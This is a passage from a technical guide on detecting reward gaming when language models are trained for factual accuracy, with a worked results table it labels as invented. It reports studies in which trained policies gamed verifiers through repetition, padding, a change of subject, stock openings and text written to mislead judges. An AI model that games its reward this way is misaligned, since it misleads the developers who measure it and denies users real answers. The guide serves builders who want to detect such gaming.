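Repetition can also raise a model's reward in simulated medical consultations, where redundant questions can help it cover more of the checklist. *Baichuan-M3* therefore multiplies the conversation's reward by a factor for each exchange, such as 0.1 for a repetition or 0.9 for stiff phrasing, and compares the result with the group's average before any penalties. Suppose a conversation's reward is 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An exchange with no penalty keeps its full advantage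 of +1, while a stiffly phrased one gets +0.2 and a repetitive one gets −6.2.

Repetition can also occur without a reward, so it isn't proof of reward gaming. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) gives an example from PAI, a method that intervenes during generation and uses no reward. In a caption of a bathroom, the model wrote that one sink was on the left and the other on the right, then wrote the same about two toilets. The caption's score for repeated four-word sequences was 0.17, compared with about 0.01 without PAI. Before blaming the reward for repetition, a builder should run the starting model with the same decoding settings.

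### What the usual safeguards prevent

The KL penalty works best against scrambled text. The starting model assigns a low probability to almost every word of such text, so the KL term grows with each token. If the trained model makes each of 20 tokens twenty times as likely as the starting model does, the KL term is $20\ln 20$, or about 60. At a penalty strength of 0.01, this takes 0.6 off the reward.

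A change of subject incurs a much smaller KL penalty. Suppose the starting model would turn to immigration law in 1% of its answers about Wildes and the trained model does so in 90%. The turn adds $\ln 90$, or about 4.5, to the KL term, which takes only 0.045 off the reward at the same strength. The facts that follow add nothing if both models are equally likely to write them after the turn. The padded answer in the earlier comparison gained 0.20 in precision, so the penalty wouldn't have prevented it. Chen and colleagues' models drifted even though their training included a KL penalty.

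Repetition and copying both incur little penalty because a language model often assigns a high probability to repeating a phrase that has already appeared several times, and it can easily continue a passage from its prompt. A stronger penalty would discourage the model from starting to repeat or copy, but it would also hold back the changes that make the model more truthful.

Format checks prevent less. Chen and colleagues give −1 to any response that doesn't put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. This keeps the scorer from missing the answer or grading the wrong part of the response. The answer about immigration law would pass, and so would a list of nouns between the right markers.

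Fluency terms score the language itself or its similarity to text that people wrote. Nguyen and colleagues tried two scores that compare captions with human ones, BERTScore for meaning and METEOR for words and their order. They gave METEOR a tenth of BERTScore's weight because it can favour short captions when the human ones are short. With both terms, the share of hallucinated objects hardly changed (6.9% instead of 6.8%), while the captions' BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with the human captions, rose from 1.5 to 6.6. BLEU wasn't part of the reward, so its rise is better evidence that the captions improved than the rise in BERTScore from 86.9 to 92.4.

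These two terms require human captions, and text can resemble those captions without being true. Training on CIDEr, a similar score, increased hallucination in one of the captioning models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested. A grammar score without reference captions avoids that problem but can't detect padding or drift, because the unwanted text is fluent. Detecting those requires a measure of relevance to the question or the image.

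### Are invented citations reward gaming?

References to nonexistent papers are a kind of padding that makes an answer look well supported. If the verifier checks a claim but not the reference attached to it, a true claim with an invented source passes. Training might encourage such references if the people or models rating answers score them higher for citing sources but don't look the sources up.

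Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea in a pre-registered study, which means that the hypotheses and the analysis plan were on record before any data came in. The study used 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. A third of them asked about well-known works, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. The twelve models were three base models, which had only learned to predict text, and three later training stages of each. They answered every question with four different prompts, including a neutral one and one that asked for at least two citations. Naboulsi later added three more models. The table shows the probability that a response contains at least one fabricated citation, as estimated with a regression model:

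| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Nine models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Four base models | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Eleven models with further training | 35.2% | 74.9% |

These estimates differ from the observed shares. For the first twelve models, the observed share fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in the base models and rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in the others.

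By either measure, asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the models with further training. Longer answers explain only part of this, since the estimate was 45% for a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates aren't evidence that their citations were more accurate. One of them gave a citation in 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for its final version. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model added later, cited often, and its observed share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for sources.

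Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, using no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored a fully trained model's output higher than that of its base version in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance, so the preference model was rewarding quantity. This shows that a carelessly designed reward could favour invented citations, but not that any developer's reward did.

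Two results count against reward gaming as the cause. First, Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the model can't recall the source but a plausible invented one would look right. With twelve models, the increase for obscure works was not significantly larger than for well-known works, and with fifteen it was, if anything, slightly smaller. Second, most of the increase had already happened after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models at that stage and 17 times after preference training, and later training did not raise them.

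Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they don't have. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which this study didn't do. The exact rates are also uncertain, because a language model judged most of the citations. In a hand check of 150 citations, 78% of those it labelled fabricated were fabricated, and it caught 78% of the fabricated ones. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters, and none was a closed commercial system.

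A builder can avoid making the problem worse without knowing its cause. The reward should give no credit for the number of citations, and a citation should earn credit only after a program has found the cited work and confirmed that it supports the claim.

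## Checking a training run for gaming

A rising reward doesn't rule out gaming, because gaming also raises the reward. Anyone deciding whether to accept a trained model needs measurements that training didn't optimize, and has to prepare most of them before the run starts.

### Over-optimization

Training against an imperfect reward often helps at first and does harm later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward (the score used in training) goes with a lower true reward. This is hard to observe because true quality is expensive to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's rankings of pairs of responses. When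 a policy was trained against one of the smaller models, its gold score rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, which is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of about 7 to about 20. In Gao and colleagues' fits, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, so larger reward models helped mainly by lowering $\beta$.

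The same curve appears with current rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late answers to these questions were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all hit the length limit.

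The gap between two judges means little by itself, since one may simply be more lenient. The direction of the curves is more informative. Take the verifier from the section on labels, which catches 92% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a share $p$ of the claims is true, the share that passes is

$$0.08+0.87\,p$$

A verifier with constant error rates can score a real improvement in precision from 80% to 90% as a rise from 78% to 86%. Constant error rates shrink the change but can't reverse it. If the training verifier's score rises while true precision falls, its error rates must have changed, most likely because the policy has found false claims that the verifier passes. In practice, another judge estimates true precision, and its errors can also change during training, so a divergence between the two scores is a strong warning but not proof.

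### Before training

**Acceptance measures.** The builder should write down the limits before seeing any results, because some measure will nearly always favour the new model. For a general question-answering model, reasonable limits might be:

- at least 95% as many correct claims as the starting model;
- at most two thirds as many wrong claims;
- refusals on no more than 3% of the questions that the starting model gets right;
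- a win rate of at least 50% against the starting model for answer relevance.

**Held-out prompts.** Checking a run takes two sets of held-out prompts, a small one for the curves during training and a larger one kept unused until the end. In their rubric experiments, Wang and colleagues used 50 questions per test during training and 256 afterwards. With a pass rate near 40%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 50 questions and 6 for 256, so the small sets can show a collapse but not which of two good checkpoints is better.

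**Human checks of labels.** The verdicts that people check should include some on the highest-scoring responses, because training makes such responses more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy on these responses determines the outcome of training more than its average accuracy does.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. In one controlled study, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this damage. In another study, the judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought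 Process:". Before training, a builder should therefore test the scorer with empty answers, single punctuation marks, stock openings and fluent text that makes no claims, and fix it if any of them earns a good reward.

The monitoring also needs to be tested. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study when a policy exploits them. Similarly, a short training run with a deliberately flawed verifier would show whether the builder's monitoring detects gaming.

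### Separate verifiers for training and evaluation

Chen and colleagues used Llama models during training to judge relevance and to run their faster version of VeriScore. For the final evaluation, they switched to GPT-4o and the original VeriScore, which has its own fine-tuned extractor and verifier. A policy that had only learned to satisfy the training models should therefore have scored worse in the final evaluation.

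This separation is weaker for facts than for relevance. Both versions of VeriScore look for the same kind of claim, search Google for it and compare it with the results. Both can therefore accept a popular myth that web pages repeat or reject an obscure truth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing against one such system may fit the model to that system's quirks, and they did no human validation because of the cost.

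A second verifier of the same design can miss the same problem as the first. In their run that rewarded precision and detail but not relevance, the original VeriScore confirmed the gain in precision, but GPT-4o mostly preferred the untrained model's answers. Neither version of VeriScore checks whether a fact belongs in the answer.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a verifier does. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would have done so on fewer than one. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\bar\phi$, their effective number is

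$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and two are equivalent to 1.4. The correlation was measured on difficult items that people also disagreed on, so it may be lower on plain facts. Still, a builder who can afford one more check should probably use a different kind of evidence, such as reference answers or people, rather than a third language model with the same search results.

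A check that uses no model can reveal a problem that the training verifier's scores don't show. On ConFiQA, FSPO raised the share of faithful answers by Qwen3-8B from 68% to 95%, according to the verifier that Li and colleagues used for training. But accuracy, measured by a simple match with the reference answers, fell from 71% to 66%. The verifier may still have been right, since an answer can agree with the documents without answering the question.

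### During training

At regular intervals, the builder should have the current policy answer the small held-out set, always with the same decoding settings, and plot the results beside the reward. The reward rises in every row of this table:

| What else happens | Likely gaming | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, length and coverage fall | omission | correct claims per answer where the starting model did well |
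| Refusals rise | evasion | whether the starting model could answer the refused questions |
| Length holds, checkable claims fall | vague statements | the answers with the fewest claims |
| Claims and length rise, relevance falls | padding or a change of subject | the share of claims that concern the question |
| Claims rise, distinct claims don't | repetition | near-duplicate claims |
| Overlap with the source rises | copying | long runs of words from the document |
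| Distance jumps, answers begin alike | broken text or a phrase that fools the verifier | the most common openings |
| The held-out verifier's score falls, the rest holds | errors peculiar to the training verifier | claims on which the two verifiers disagree |

These patterns justify a closer look but don't prove gaming. For example, a falling claim count is harmless if only false claims disappear, so plotting correct and false claims separately is useful.

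Distance from the starting model is the hardest curve to read. It grows throughout ordinary training, so growth alone isn't a sign of gaming. A small distance doesn't rule gaming out either, because a change of subject barely increases it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples does, and they warn against using it to compare methods. It works better as the horizontal axis when comparing runs of the same method.

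Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, devised a more sensitive measure. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited rubric points that three stronger models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The measure counts only new credits because points that the starting model already covered would hide the change. It suits checklists, whose points stay the same between checkpoints. For free claims, a builder can track the share of passed claims that the held-out verifier rejects.

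### Choosing a checkpoint

The checkpoint with the highest reward is usually one of the last, whether or not the model is still improving. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at the final checkpoint or one evaluation before it. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, so a fixed early-stopping rule would have cut that run short.

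A better procedure is to discard every checkpoint that breaks one of the limits, then rank the rest by the held-out score. The highest of thirty noisy scores is partly due to luck, so if several checkpoints are within the margin of error, the earliest is the safer choice. The later ones have moved further from the starting model without a demonstrable gain. The final figures then come from the large untouched set. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the last checkpoint, so that readers can see how much the results depended on which checkpoint was chosen.

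Stopping training at the right point can give much of the benefit of other safeguards. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the settings. Yang, Guo and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's points at each step so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. This slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak on medical questions.

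Frequent evaluation with a strong judge is expensive. The strong judge used by Yang, Guo and colleagues cost at least 20 times as much per token as their training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers per question, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. They tested the signal only on rubric rewards, so for a factuality reward it can supplement the held-out verifier but not yet replace it.

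### After training

The held-out verifier should now score the chosen checkpoint and the starting model on the large set. If there are two judges, their results belong in separate columns, because an average can hide disagreement between them. Wang and colleagues' two judges, for example, ranked two trained Qwen models in opposite orders on biographies written from a reference text. Gemini rated 25% of answers fully grounded for the model trained with the general-signals reward and 21% for the one trained with the combined reward, while GPT-OSS-120B rated 30% and 38% fully grounded.

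It also helps to measure the verifier's errors again on the trained model's output. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them got stronger.

Next, someone has to read the answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges and evaluated them with a much larger one. Policies trained against small reasoning judges also scored higher with the larger judge, which would normally count as success. One policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash when a separate judge, GPT-4.1, compared them. Reading the outputs showed that the policy had learned to write text that misleads judges instead of doing the task.

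A random sample of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a habit that appears in 5% of answers. The reader should see answers from both models, mixed and without scores. Reading only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers helps find bugs but gives little evidence of how common they are.

The last step is to test what the reward left out. This includes checking unrelated tasks, such as the creative writing that suffered under a grounding reward, and judging the same answers by other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues showed three strong judges pairs of answers from before and after the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. When given the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness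 by 2.9. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including content, so even a judge that applied the rubric accurately rewarded long answers with more errors.

### A worked results table

Suppose two training runs start from the same model, and the builder tests all three models on 100 held-out questions. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
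| Precision | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Questions refused | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Claims per answer | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Correct claims in total | 1,520 | 760 | 1,710 |
| Wrong claims in total | 380 | 40 | 190 |
| Checklist points covered | 60% | 31% | 63% |
| Refusals where the starting model was right | – | 14% | 1% |
| Relevance win rate | – | 33% | 55% |

A gives the reader half as many correct facts as the starting model did. Ranking by precision alone would still put A first, because its precision rose 15 points and B's rose only 10.

 

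A meets only one of the four limits fixed before training, the limit on wrong claims. It removes 340 errors but loses 760 correct claims, and it refuses questions that the starting model could answer. B meets all four limits, halves the number of errors and adds 190 correct claims.

A could still be the right choice where errors are very harmful. If one wrong claim does as much harm as $w$ correct claims do good, A's answers are worth $760-40w$ and B's are worth $1{,}710-190w$. A is better than B only when $w$ is above 6.3, which may be true of drug doses but probably not of general questions. B is better than the starting model for any $w$.

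Even then, A's 15-point gain in precision may not come from better knowledge. To check, the builder can prompt the starting model to give only the ten claims it is surest of, and allow it to decline when unsure. If those claims are also 95% correct, prompting alone would have produced the same gain as the training run.
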